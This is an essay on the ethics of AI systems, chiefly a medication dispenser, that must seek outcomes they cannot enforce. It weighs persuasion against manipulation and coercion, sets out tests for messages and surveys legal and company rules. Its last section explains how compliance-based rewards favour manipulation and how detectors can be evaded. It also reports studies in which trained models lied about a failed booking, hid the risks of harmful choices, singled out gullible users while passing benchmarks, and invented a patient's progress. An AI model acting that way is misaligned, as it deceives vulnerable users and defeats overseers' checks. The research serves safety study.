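# AI That Is Responsible for Outcomes It Cannot Enforce

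## Responsible for a result but unable to compel it

Some AI systems are responsible for a result that depends on another person's decision. A medication reminder has to get a patient to take a pill, a drowsiness alarm has to get a driver to stop and rest, and a tutoring program has to get a pupil to learn. None of these systems can make the person comply. Work on the problem comes from moral philosophy, the law of contract and negligence, and experiments on how people react to machines.

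Suppose a 78-year-old woman lives alone and has a prescription for a daily blood-pressure tablet. Her hospital has lent her a talking dispenser, whose task is to see that she takes the tablet. At eight in the morning, it tells her the tablet is ready. She is of sound mind and heard the reminder clearly, but she answers that she won't take the tablet today, and the drawer stays shut.

### What the dispenser could do next

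It could explain what the tablet does and the risks of missing a dose, ask why she doesn't want it, or suggest taking it after breakfast if it upsets her stomach. This is persuasion, which means influencing what someone decides while leaving the decision to them.

It could also falsely tell her that a single missed tablet usually causes a stroke, or use a wounded tone of voice to make her feel she has let somebody down. That is manipulation, influence that works by deceiving someone or getting round their judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including exaggerating the drawbacks of a choice, playing on a fear, inducing guilt and continual nagging. Nagging is a particular concern for a device that relies mainly on repetition. People commonly consider it manipulative, although theories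 that define manipulation as covert influence exclude it because it is done openly. If manipulation means getting round someone's judgement, a repeated reminder becomes manipulative when it works by wearing her down rather than by jogging her memory.

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes two kinds. Physical coercion acts on the body, as when a robot arm pushes a tablet into a patient's mouth. Volitional coercion arranges a person's situation so that they must act to avoid harm, as when a machine credibly warns the patient that she will lose her home care unless she swallows the tablet. Kiener notes that almost all theorists think only people can coerce. On that view, the coercer in both examples would be the hospital or company that set the machine up to behave that way.

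Threats can be hard to recognise. Suppose the dispenser also controls her television, has switched it off, and now proposes to switch it back on if she takes the tablet. This is an offer compared with leaving the television off, but a threat compared with letting her use her own television, which she has a right to do. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article shaped the modern debate, held that a proposal should be compared with the course of events the person herself would prefer. By that test, the dispenser is threatening her. It is probably not coercing her, though, because most people can tolerate a morning without television.

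Someone who makes a serious threat normally has the power to carry it out. Enforcement power is the ability to make someone comply by force, by blocking the alternatives or by imposing penalties. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, argues that philosophers since Nozick have focused too much on the pressure a threat puts on the will and too little on this power. Police and robbers both use it directly when they grab or confine someone, and indirectly when they threaten to. A dispenser with no connection to the hospital's home-care list could still tell a patient that she will lose her place on it. The dispenser would have no enforcement power and the announcement would be a lie, so it would be manipulation, whatever else it was.

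Psychiatric wards have long used forms of pressure that fall between explaining and forcing. In *Voluntary in quotation marks*, Potthoff, Gather and colleagues (2022) describe Szmukler and Appelbaum's ladder of such pressures, which rises from persuasion through interpersonal leverage (warmth or disappointment that depends on what the patient does) and inducements to threats. *Clinical Relevance of Informal Coercion in Psychiatric Treatment*, a review, places compulsory treatment at the top. The greater the pressure, the stronger the justification it needs. Potthoff and colleagues interviewed 14 people in Germany who had experienced coercion in mental healthcare. One recalled staff promising a packet of tobacco for attending occupational therapy. Another asked what some tablets were and was told it was none of their business. How much pressure people felt depended heavily on the institution,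 the relationship and what went unsaid, so a polite sentence from a dispenser that reports to a hospital may put more pressure on a patient than its wording suggests.

The remaining option is escalation, which means passing a matter to a person or body with more authority or ability to act. The dispenser could message its overseer, the person the hospital appointed to receive its notifications, perhaps a nurse. EthEl, a research prototype, was an early attempt to automate the choice between reminding a patient again and notifying an overseer. Escalation doesn't compel anyone by itself, and the nurse may just phone for a chat. But she may have powers that the dispenser lacks, and the prospect of her using them can have the same effect as a threat. One person whom Potthoff and colleagues interviewed had gone into hospital believing that their mother would probably have arranged an involuntary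 admission if they had refused.

### What "responsible" can mean

Suppose the woman refuses the tablet most mornings for a month and then has a stroke. Her family asks who was responsible. "Responsible" has at least five senses here, and a party can be responsible in one but not another. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes most of them using categories from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

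One question is what caused the stroke. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. Her refusals, a doctor's failure to review the prescription after she complained of dizziness, and a dispenser that gave spoken reminders only when she was out can all be causes in this sense, whether or not anyone was at fault.

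They could also be asking whose job it was. A role brings tasks, moral duties and legal duties, and Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have only tasks. It is not a legal person, and in their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. So when the hospital calls the dispenser "responsible" for the tablet, it can only mean that dispensing the tablet is the dispenser's task. The moral and legal duties stay with the people and organisations around it, including the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use.

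To deserve blame, a party must also have been a cause of the result, had a real choice, been able to foresee the result, and fallen short of a duty or a decent standard of care. People disagree about how far anyone can deserve blame for what another adult freely chose.

A person or organisation can legally owe compensation without being to blame. To succeed in a negligence claim, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. But an employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence without having been negligent itself. *What's my role? (2024)*, a paper on safety-critical AI, points out that this vicarious responsibility does not require the employer to have helped cause the harm. If the nurse ignored thirty alerts, the hospital might have to pay for her failure even though its managers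 had done everything properly.

Responsibility can also mean answerability, which is having to explain what happened and accept the consequences. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, as summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked (2022)*, includes this in moral responsibility. Answerability should be kept separate from blame because the nurse may owe the family a full account of every alert and what she did about it, and that account may show that she did nothing wrong. The Declaration also treats responsibility as a relation, so it matters whether she must answer to the patient, the family or the hospital.

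People's ordinary judgements do not follow these divisions neatly. In a study of bail decisions, *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI (2021)*, participants assigned tasks, authority and obligations to humans more than to AI systems, but spread causal responsibility, blame and liability about evenly between the two. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of handing moral duties to a machine can help companies avoid their own, and a public willing to blame the dispenser makes this easier.

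### Effort and result

How much can be expected from the dispenser depends on whether the hospital has in mind a duty of result or a duty of effort. A duty of result is breached if the result does not come about, whatever steps were taken. A courier who promises to bring the tablets to the woman's door by noon has such a duty, and breaches it by arriving late, even if a blameless puncture caused the delay. A duty of effort requires reasonable steps towards a result. A visiting nurse who undertakes to help the woman keep up with her tablets has this kind of duty. If the nurse explains, listens, reminds and reports problems to the doctor, she has fulfilled it, even in a week when the woman takes none of them.

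The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, distinguish a duty to achieve a result from a duty to make an effort, in an article reproduced in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*. The effort required is what a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances. The factors for deciding which duty a party has taken on include the wording of the contract, its price and other terms, the risk normally involved in achieving the result, and the other party's ability to influence performance (UNIDROIT, 2016).

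The risk of failure strongly suggests that the dispenser has a duty to make an effort rather than to achieve the result, because patients often refuse medicine. The other party's influence is a less certain guide because it depends on who bought the service. If the woman hired the dispenser herself, she is the other party and completely controls the result. If the hospital hired it, the hospital is the other party and can no more make her swallow the tablet than the dispenser can. The contract's wording and price can outweigh both factors. For example, a company that sells a guaranteed rate of adherence (the extent to which patients take medication as prescribed) has chosen to bear the risk that patients will refuse.

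Porter and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from engineering. They argue that a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the capabilities and support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. "Make sure she takes it" is clear, but a machine that can only talk cannot achieve it. It also conflicts with the operators' duty to respect a competent patient's refusal. The dispenser can carry out the instruction "Remind her, find out why she refuses, and tell the nurse if she keeps refusing."

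### Why the system lacks the power to compel

The simplest reason an AI cannot compel a result is that it has no means of doing so. A speaker on a kitchen counter can talk and send messages, but people can easily ignore both. *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (Chang, Rea and colleagues, 2025) mentions a robot that asked people to keep a safe distance from one another and got no response, and others that children abused while the robots were making requests.

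An AI that cannot force people to act can still influence them. Chang and colleagues showed 942 people videos of a humanoid robot that gave instructions but could not penalize anyone for ignoring them. In some versions the robot conversed freely, paused for irregular lengths of time, moved at uneven speeds and seemed aware of people it was not looking at. Viewers of those versions complied with more of its requests, even though they rated its authority lower.

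Sometimes designers could give a system the means to enforce a result but choose not to. Engineers have built a robot that spreads its arms to block people's way and send them to another exit, and someone could wire a dispenser to a door lock. Chang and colleagues caution that blocking and scolding may be inappropriate or counterproductive in schools and medical settings, the same places where a designer might be tempted to guarantee a result.

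The remaining reason is that people would not accept a machine using force even if it could. The best evidence comes from *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023), which reports a round of interviews and four experiments with 2,150 participants in total. The experiments used a short story set in 2035, in which a patient in compulsory treatment refuses a medicine. The chief physician has ordered the nurse to make sure the patient takes it, although the nurse has reason to think the patient could do without it. Some participants read about a human nurse and others about a robot. The nurse either medicates the patient by force or defies the order and respects the refusal. Participants then rated ten statements about the nurse's conduct, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane, on a seven-point scale.

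In the first experiment, with 135 visitors to a Finnish library, people rated forced medication about one point lower when a robot did it than when a human did. They rated the two equally when the nurse respected the patient's refusal. Overall, participants preferred nurses of either kind who did not force the medication. Later experiments tested possible explanations for the gap, but it persisted when the story described the robot as highly competent, when the patient died the next day of an unrelated illness, and when the doctor giving the orders was itself an AI. Participants preferred the nurse to obey the doctor in only one case, when the story presented a human nurse as incompetent.

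The interviews, with 30 residents of Finnish care homes whose average age was 80, suggest why force might be worse from a machine. The residents heard only the version in which a robot uses force, and many were so disturbed by the patient's loss of control that they forgot about the robot. When asked to imagine a human nurse instead, some found the idea even worse, because a human would know what they were doing. But many said that a human could at least give reasons, or go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. The residents often could not say who should ultimately be held responsible, but they were adamant that it was not the robot.

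These judgements are about a story that favours the patient, because the patient could manage without the drug. A refusal of insulin might have produced different ratings. An earlier survey that Laakasuo and colleagues cite found that people's views of what a care robot may do varied with the seriousness of the patient's condition and with whether the robot merely repeated its request or gave the medicine by force. The experiments are evidence that people object fairly firmly to machines using force on an unwilling patient when the drug is dispensable, as it is in a great many cases of refused tablets.

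### Three settings

Medication reminders go mostly to adults who have the right to refuse and who mainly risk their own health, often over weeks or months. Safety warnings may leave a driver only seconds to respond, and a driver who ignores one can kill somebody else. People also respond less to these warnings after many have proved unnecessary, a problem called alert fatigue. In classrooms, the person who refuses is usually a child, and any authority the software has comes from a teacher. In all three settings, designers and deployers have to decide how the system may persuade, when it should escalate, and who is responsible for the result if the person still refuses.

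## Which ways of persuading are acceptable

The dispenser may persuade the woman to take her tablet, but it may not manipulate her. Building that rule into a machine requires a way to tell the two apart, and philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. Most say that it bypasses reason, or that it is a kind of trickery, hidden influence or pressure, but each of these definitions has a convincing counterexample.

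### What makes an influence manipulative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, because few real tactics go that far. Subliminal advertising would, if it worked as well as people imagine and a message too brief to notice could make a viewer want a drink. But someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip can still think, and people still call guilt trips manipulative. Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation is too broad. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell a smoker nothing new, yet they don't obviously manipulate him. A candidate who dresses well for an interview doesn't manipulate the panel either, although her clothes are poor evidence of how she works.

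Some philosophers therefore hold that a manipulator makes a person's reasoning worse rather than bypassing it. In Moti Gorin's version, the manipulator deliberately influences the person in a way that does not track reasons. It is hard to decide whose view of the reasons should count. The woman may see a good reason to skip a tablet that makes her dizzy, while her doctor sees a stronger reason for her to take it.

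Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives the best-known version of the trickery account. It compares a manipulator to someone adjusting levers inside another person. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. A belief should be true and relevant, a desire should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and an emotion should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to move a lever away from what he himself sees as its ideal setting.

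This explains why sulking can be manipulative even when it deceives nobody. In one of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants to eat, so his sulking gives her no false belief, but it makes his wishes weigh more with her than they should on her night. A dispenser that spoke in a hurt voice would do the same to the woman, and it would also be lying about having feelings.

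Nagging is harder to explain as trickery. A woman who swallows her tablet to silence the dispenser may have no false beliefs or disproportionate feelings. *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses pressure tactics like this as counterexamples to the trickery account. It argues instead that manipulators are negligent, in that they don't care whether their influence shows the other person any reason to act.

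Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their paper *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) applies the idea to the internet, defining online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. This definition fits a website that tests a hundred layouts to find the one that keeps people clicking, but not nagging, which is done openly.

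A defender of this view can reply that open pressure is always something else. If the target can't resist it, it is coercion, and if she can resist but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because it would put a dispenser that heaps guilt on a lonely woman in the same category as one that explains what her tablet does.

The pressure account comes closest to describing what happens in the woman's kitchen. In 1986 Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. They called this manipulation because the pressure is real but falls short of coercion. A lie told pleasantly is a counterexample to this account. If the dispenser calmly says that one missed tablet usually causes a stroke,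 it puts no pressure on her beyond what the false belief creates. Pressure can also occur without manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who keeps offering good arguments after the listener has asked him to stop is overstepping, but doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone.

*Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) tries to explain both kinds of manipulation as attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a mistaken belief or feeling. Pressure produces a mistaken choice, because the target gives in against her own better judgement, which philosophers call acting akratically. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) sets out the current version, which Noggle also defends in a 2025 book. This theory is the most promising of these for a designer because it explains why both a lie and a wounded voice are wrong.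 But pressure may not always work by weakening someone's will, since the woman could sensibly decide that a quiet morning is worth one tablet.

### Five tests for a message

A hospital can't wait for philosophers to agree on a definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill has argued that in applied ethics a shared definition often matters less than finding the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and asking whether influence with that feature is wrong. The disputes above point to five such features, and a designer can turn each into a question about anything the dispenser might do.

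- Is it true? This covers misleading emphasis and invented feelings as well as false statements.
- Would it survive disclosure? Imagine the dispenser adding, "I put it this way because people who hear it this way take more tablets." If the message would stop working, or if she would be angry to find out, it fails.
- Does it engage reasons she already has, such as wanting to stay out of hospital, or does it only make refusing unpleasant?
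- Did she agree to influence of this kind? Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship, and those terms vary. A player who enters a card game accepts bluffing. A patient who accepts a reminder service has accepted reminders.
- Can she end it by saying no? This deals with the person who won't stop arguing, whether or not he counts as a manipulator.

None of these questions depends on what the dispenser intended. This is an advantage because Noggle's 1996 definition depends on the manipulator's own opinion of what the other person should believe and feel, and a dispenser probably has no such opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries many notifications and keeps whichever ones change behaviour most. It could end up using tactics that people would call manipulative in a human, although nobody chose them. The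 next section covers how training on compliance produces such tactics. Some philosophers say the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense, and others blame designers who took too little care. A hospital can apply the five questions without resolving this disagreement.

The table shows how they apply to the woman's refusal. The assumptions are that when the hospital lent her the dispenser, she agreed to reminders, information about her medicine, and reports to her doctor about missed doses, and that she can tell the dispenser to stop for the day.

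| What the dispenser does | True? | Survives disclosure? | Engages her reasons? | Agreed to? | Can she end it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder: the tablet is ready | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she had forgotten | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Statement of risk, in proportion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Question about why she is refusing | Makes no claim | Yes, if it acts on the answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable, and often the best next step |
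| Favourable framing: nine in ten people have no side effects | Yes, but one-sided | Doubtful | Partly | No | No, if she doesn't notice it | Give both figures |
| Appeal to family: she wants to be well for a wedding | Yes, if she told it so | Yes | Yes | Only if she raised it | Yes | Acceptable once |
| Reward: a favourite song afterwards | Yes | Yes | Adds a new reason | Only if she chose it | Yes | Acceptable if she chose it |
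| Fear: a lurid description of a stroke | Exaggerated | No | Distorts a real one | No | Not easily, as the fear lingers | Unacceptable |
| Guilt: the nurses work so hard for her | Perhaps | No | No | No | Not easily | Unacceptable |
| Feigned sadness | No | No | No | No | Only by taking the tablet | Unacceptable |
| False claim about missed tablets | No | No | Corrupts them | No | No | Unacceptable |
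| Threat to tell the doctor | Yes, if it would | Yes, she knows what it is doing | No | She agreed to reports, not threats | Only by taking the tablet | Unacceptable; explain the reporting rule instead |

The patient's agreement can make a reward acceptable. It could even make nagging acceptable if she once told the dispenser to keep pressing her until she gave in, provided she can change her mind. But it can do little to justify a false claim about her medicine, because she needs accurate information to agree to anything else.

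Threats are useful for checking the tests. A threat can be completely true and open, so a designer who relied on honesty alone would allow it.

### Telling the doctor: a warning or a threat

The last row needs more care, because the dispenser should tell the doctor if the woman keeps refusing. Robert Nozick's work on coercion helps here too. He distinguished a threat from a warning by asking why the speaker would carry out the unwelcome step. Suppose an employer tells his workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. The same words could be a warning or a threat. If higher wages would put him out of business, he is warning them. If he could afford to stay open but would close to punish the vote, or to make them afraid of it, he is threatening them.

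Now suppose the hospital requires the dispenser to tell the doctor about three missed doses in a row, because the prescription may need changing. On the third morning, the dispenser tells the woman that it will report today's refusal under that rule. This is a warning, because the report would go out whether or not mentioning it changed her mind, and its purpose is to get her prescription reviewed. If there is no such rule, and the dispenser brings up the doctor only because its other messages have failed, it is making a threat.

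A designer can check which of the two a system is doing. Does it send the report even when that has no prospect of changing her behaviour? Did she learn about the rule when the dispenser arrived, or only when she refused? Does it ever use the report to bargain, by offering to withhold it if she takes a tablet?

Reporting her in secret would be worse. The dispenser would avoid making a threat, but it would fail the disclosure test, and the woman would lose the chance to give the doctor her own account. So it should tell her about the report in a neutral voice and add that she can ring the doctor herself. Some pressure will remain, since even a proper warning may lead a patient who dreads the doctor's disapproval, like the one in the 1986 example, to take the tablet. The hospital can reduce that pressure by making sure that the call after a report begins with a question rather than a scolding.

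### Hard cases

Nudges are the most disputed case. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence built into a decision to help people choose better. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more readily when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that a surgeon has to give one figure or the other, or put one first if she gives both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to bump a rival job candidate out of the door to make him late for his interview.

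The subway story shows that an influence isn't acceptable just because some influence was unavoidable, but it doesn't show what the surgeon should say. The dispenser could reasonably give both figures, in an order that nobody chose for its effect on how many tablets patients take. A nudge the woman can see is easier to defend. If the dispenser stands next to her kettle, she knows why it is there and can move it.

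Emotional appeals can also be accurate. Noggle imagines someone who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. He calls this a kind of counselling because it brings the listener's feelings closer to what the facts warrant. A ban on all emotional appeals would rule out mentioning the wedding in the table, which may be the woman's own best reason for wanting to stay well. It would also rest on the odd idea that respecting people means influencing them only by cold argument.

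People disagree about how much fear or hope a situation deserves, and Noggle concedes that there may be no objective standard. By his definition, a sincere person doesn't manipulate anyone, even if his view is absurd. A company that sincerely regarded every missed dose as an emergency could frighten its customers every morning without manipulating them. This is a good reason not to let the company decide how much fear is warranted. The dispenser should base the strength of its appeals on the clinical risk of missing that particular drug. It should also keep track of what it has already said, because a mention of the wedding that is fair once becomes a guilt trip when repeated for thirty mornings.

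Most philosophers think that manipulation can sometimes be justified. The standard example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Many describe manipulation as *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, because so much of it just smooths over awkward moments between people.

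Suppose a confused patient is holding a second full dose of a dangerous drug, and the dispenser could delay him by falsely saying that his doctor is about to call. The case for lying is obvious, since the drug could kill him and the lie would only delay him a few minutes. But the dispenser may be wrong about what he is holding. The same software would also run in thousands of other homes, and patients who learned that it lied in emergencies would have a reason to doubt its real warnings. It usually has honest options too, such as stating the danger loudly and calling for help. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, the dispenser should try those first. A hospital would do better to use a dispenser that never lies and let the person who answers its call for help decide what to say. For most patients, missing one blood-pressure tablet is far less dangerous than taking this second dose.

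The five tests assume someone who can weigh reasons and agree to things, and a patient with impaired capacity may be able to do neither. For example, a man with dementia might refuse his tablets because he believes they are poison. Noggle's approach allows some ways of influencing him without argument. A soothing song that calms his groundless fear moves his feelings closer to the facts. Manipulation also sometimes seems to support a person's own decision. The encyclopedia's example is a friend who uses a manipulative tactic to stop a woman going back to an abusive partner she has firmly decided to leave. A patient who made a clear plan for treatment while she was well might be in a similar position.

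On the other hand, people who are easily confused are also easily tricked, so relaxing the rules for them removes protection where it matters most. Capacity can also come and go, and a man who can't manage his money may still know that a tablet makes him sick. The dispenser can't judge this. Someone with the legal authority to decide for him should do so, and the tests can then apply to that person. If his daughter has that authority, the tactic should be one she would approve of once she understood exactly how it works. She would probably approve of a song, but a recording of his late wife's voice telling him to swallow would be much harder to justify to her.

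### How designers have applied limits

In *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks* (2016), Wilson describes a robot called SAM whose owner, Patty, is distressed and doesn't want her medicine. SAM can exploit her attachment by crying or threatening to shut itself down, give her the medicine against her will, reason with her, or express concern and listen. Wilson points out that giving her the medicine by force could amount to battery.

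His proposed software has a fixed constraint that blocks actions marked as unethical, including emotional manipulation, however well they might work. The robot chooses among the remaining actions partly by simulating the consequences of each and adding up their value. It gives extra weight to anything that serves as a means to its goal, so harming a person to achieve the goal counts as worse than harming them as a side effect. It also adjusts the total to reflect empathy for the person. SAM might therefore prefer expressing concern to reasoning with Patty, because she might come to trust it more, even though she would be less likely to take her medicine on time.

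The fixed constraint is the most valuable part of the design, because if manipulation were just another factor to weigh, a sufficiently important tablet would outweigh it. But somebody has to tell the robot which actions count as manipulation, and Noggle argued that no list of tactics can do this, because the same tactic may be manipulative in one setting and kind in another. Crying is easy to classify, but "expressing concern" is harder, since a robot that claims to be worried about Patty may be saying something false, while one that asks what is troubling her and listens is not. Wilson's model closely matched people's judgements about trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill either one person or five, but he had not yet tested it on a robot with a patient who was refusing medicine.

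Language models write their own messages, so their designers can't inspect every line in advance. In *Never say never*, Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5, now an old model, try to persuade an elderly patient to go to physiotherapy. They generated 14 conversations, and the patient gave the same four replies in each: he wasn't in the mood, he still wasn't up for it, his knee hurt, and he thought he had the flu. The researchers varied what they told the model, such as the patient's age or an instruction to be assertive.

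The model mostly showed empathy and described the benefits of physiotherapy. In all 14 conversations, it stopped urging the patient to attend once he mentioned flu. For knee pain, however, it offered something other than physiotherapy in only three conversations. In most of the rest, it suggested that an adjusted session might help the pain, although it had no information to support this. Vonschallen and colleagues concluded that the model hadn't used manipulative tactics but might have caused harm.

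The model does worse under the truth test than in their assessment. In three of the conversations, it also referred to the patient's past achievements in therapy, and in one of these it warned that skipping a session could set back his progress. Its instructions did not mention any progress. A human carer who made that up to get a patient out of his chair would be manipulating him, even if she spoke warmly.

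The researchers also thought that the model sometimes gave up too soon. Physiotherapists and carers had told them in earlier work that an agent should make three attempts before stopping. In four conversations, the model offered alternatives in its third message, after only two refusals. The researchers suggested that this might reduce attendance, but they didn't measure attendance, and the patient was fictional. The advice also came from people who want patients to attend. A patient who has refused twice might see an alternative as the first sign that anyone was listening. Offering one doesn't have to mean giving up, since a shorter session the next day may do more good than a third argument.

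In a follow-up, 27 people in Switzerland read five of the conversations and rated every message. The more assertive they found a message, the more convincing they found it, and the link was very strong (a standardised coefficient of 0.735, against 0.175 for expressiveness). Some of that strength probably comes from the questionnaire, which counted "The message is motivating" as a sign of assertiveness. Designers should still be cautious, because if a firm manner persuades people by itself, a system can become more persuasive without offering better reasons. A later section covers the same problem with classroom robots that signal authority through their manner.

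The information a system has about its user also matters. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) proposes a Knowledge-based Persuasion Model, in which an agent's knowledge shapes how it tries to persuade, and therefore how people respond. That knowledge covers the agent itself, such as its role and personality, as well as the user and the context, including the subject. In a preliminary test, 113 people discussed fitness, nutrition and investment decisions with a chat agent based on GPT-4. They followed its recommendations more when it had information about them or about the subject. Giving it a more assertive and outgoing personality made no significant difference, which seems at odds with the Swiss ratings. The newer study deserves more weight here because it measured what people decided rather than how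 convincing they found a script, but it was small enough to have missed a real effect.

The model's creators suggest limiting the information an agent has in order to prevent manipulation. This is practical, because a hospital can check what data a dispenser holds more easily than it can check every sentence it might produce. But in the same test, agents without information about the subject sometimes invented recommendations, and the physiotherapy model might have handled the sore knee better with information about what the session involved. So a designer has to choose which facts to withhold. For example, the dispenser needs the information that the tablet makes the woman dizzy, but not that she still feels guilty about her sister's death.

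### What company and EU rules prohibit

Two leading AI companies have written rules on manipulation for their own models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude sets rules close to the tests above. Claude should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. Anthropic treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. The constitution also sets a standard of honesty high enough to rule out even white lies.

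The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibit the model from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. Selective emphasis includes the one-sided side-effect figure in the table. But the agenda behind a medication reminder is the hospital's, not the model's, so a rule about how the model may influence people, whoever set the goal, would fit the dispenser better.

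The EU AI Act is binding law, and much narrower. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and has the same harm requirement.

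Because an effect is enough, a company can't defend itself by saying it never meant its system to manipulate anyone. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system may pick up manipulative techniques in training. But the rule also requires harm, so most medication reminders fall outside it. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. It concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is lasting.

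On that reasoning, Article 5 would probably allow a dispenser to pretend to be heartbroken until the woman took a properly prescribed tablet. But doing so would fail all five tests, and Anthropic's constitution would forbid Claude to do it. The pretence might be illegal if her dizziness was a sign that the dose was too high, and it persuaded her to keep taking the tablets until she fell.

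## What happens when an AI is trained on whether people comply

A hospital that makes a dispenser responsible for tablets will probably judge it by the obvious measure, which is whether patients take them. If the manufacturer also trains the software on that measure, the software may start using guilt or false claims to persuade patients, without anyone asking for this.

### How a result becomes a reward

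The hospital wants patients to take more of their tablets. The dispenser can't detect whether a patient swallows a tablet, so the manufacturer counts a dose as taken when the drawer opens and the tablet leaves its tray. Each dose counted as taken gives a reward of 1, and each missed dose gives 0. The software tries different messages on thousands of patients and is trained to increase the reward through a process called reinforcement learning, which makes messages followed by a 1 more likely and messages followed by a 0 less likely. Over time, the dispenser comes to use mostly the messages that have emptied the most trays.

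This process doesn't favour lying as such. If plain facts worked best, training would produce a dispenser that stated plain facts. But when the woman takes her tablet, the reward is the same 1 whether she needed a reminder, came to understand the risk or gave in to guilt.

An invented example shows how much it would take to change this. Suppose an honest message gets 60% of patients to take their tablet, and a guilt-inducing one gets 72%. Their average rewards are 0.60 and 0.72, so training favours guilt. The manufacturer then adds a detector and subtracts a penalty, P, whenever the detector catches manipulation. If it catches a share d of the guilt-inducing messages and never flags an honest one, guilt earns 0.72 − P × d on average. Honesty wins only if

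P × d > 0.12

If a detector catches 30% of guilt trips, the penalty for each one it catches therefore has to be more than 40% of the software's reward for a tablet.

Real detectors also flag some honest messages. If f is the share of honest messages flagged, the condition becomes P × (d − f) > 0.12. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of realistic values. The study tested whether detectors could spot customer-service assistants using something a customer had disclosed, such as money trouble, to push the option the company wanted. Detectors trained for the task were right 79% of the time from the reply alone, while AI judges without that training averaged at most 62%. Half of the test replies were manipulative, so these accuracies correspond to a d − f of 0.58 and 0.24. The penalty in the example would have to exceed about 0.2 with the trained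 detector and 0.5 with the untrained judge.

Those low penalties are enough only if the detector keeps working equally well while the software trains against it. Suppose the software finds a gentler guilt trip, such as "I'll leave it out for you, then. I do hope you'll be all right." It persuades 68% of patients, and the detector catches it only 5% of the time. With a penalty of 0.5, this message still scores 0.655 on average, more than the honest message. The penalty would have to exceed 1.6 for the honest message to score higher. If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of honest messages, no penalty is large enough, because any penalty lowers both average scores by the same amount.

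### What happened when researchers tried it

In an early experiment on this problem, Williams, Carroll and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down if the model admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to do it. This behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

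The researchers then made most users in a therapy setting sensible. Only a few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging things like drug use. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to identify them and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A hospital that checked a random sample of its dispenser's conversations could easily miss the same pattern.

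When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but the same justification would be readily available to a model running a medication dispenser, since the medication is meant to help the user.

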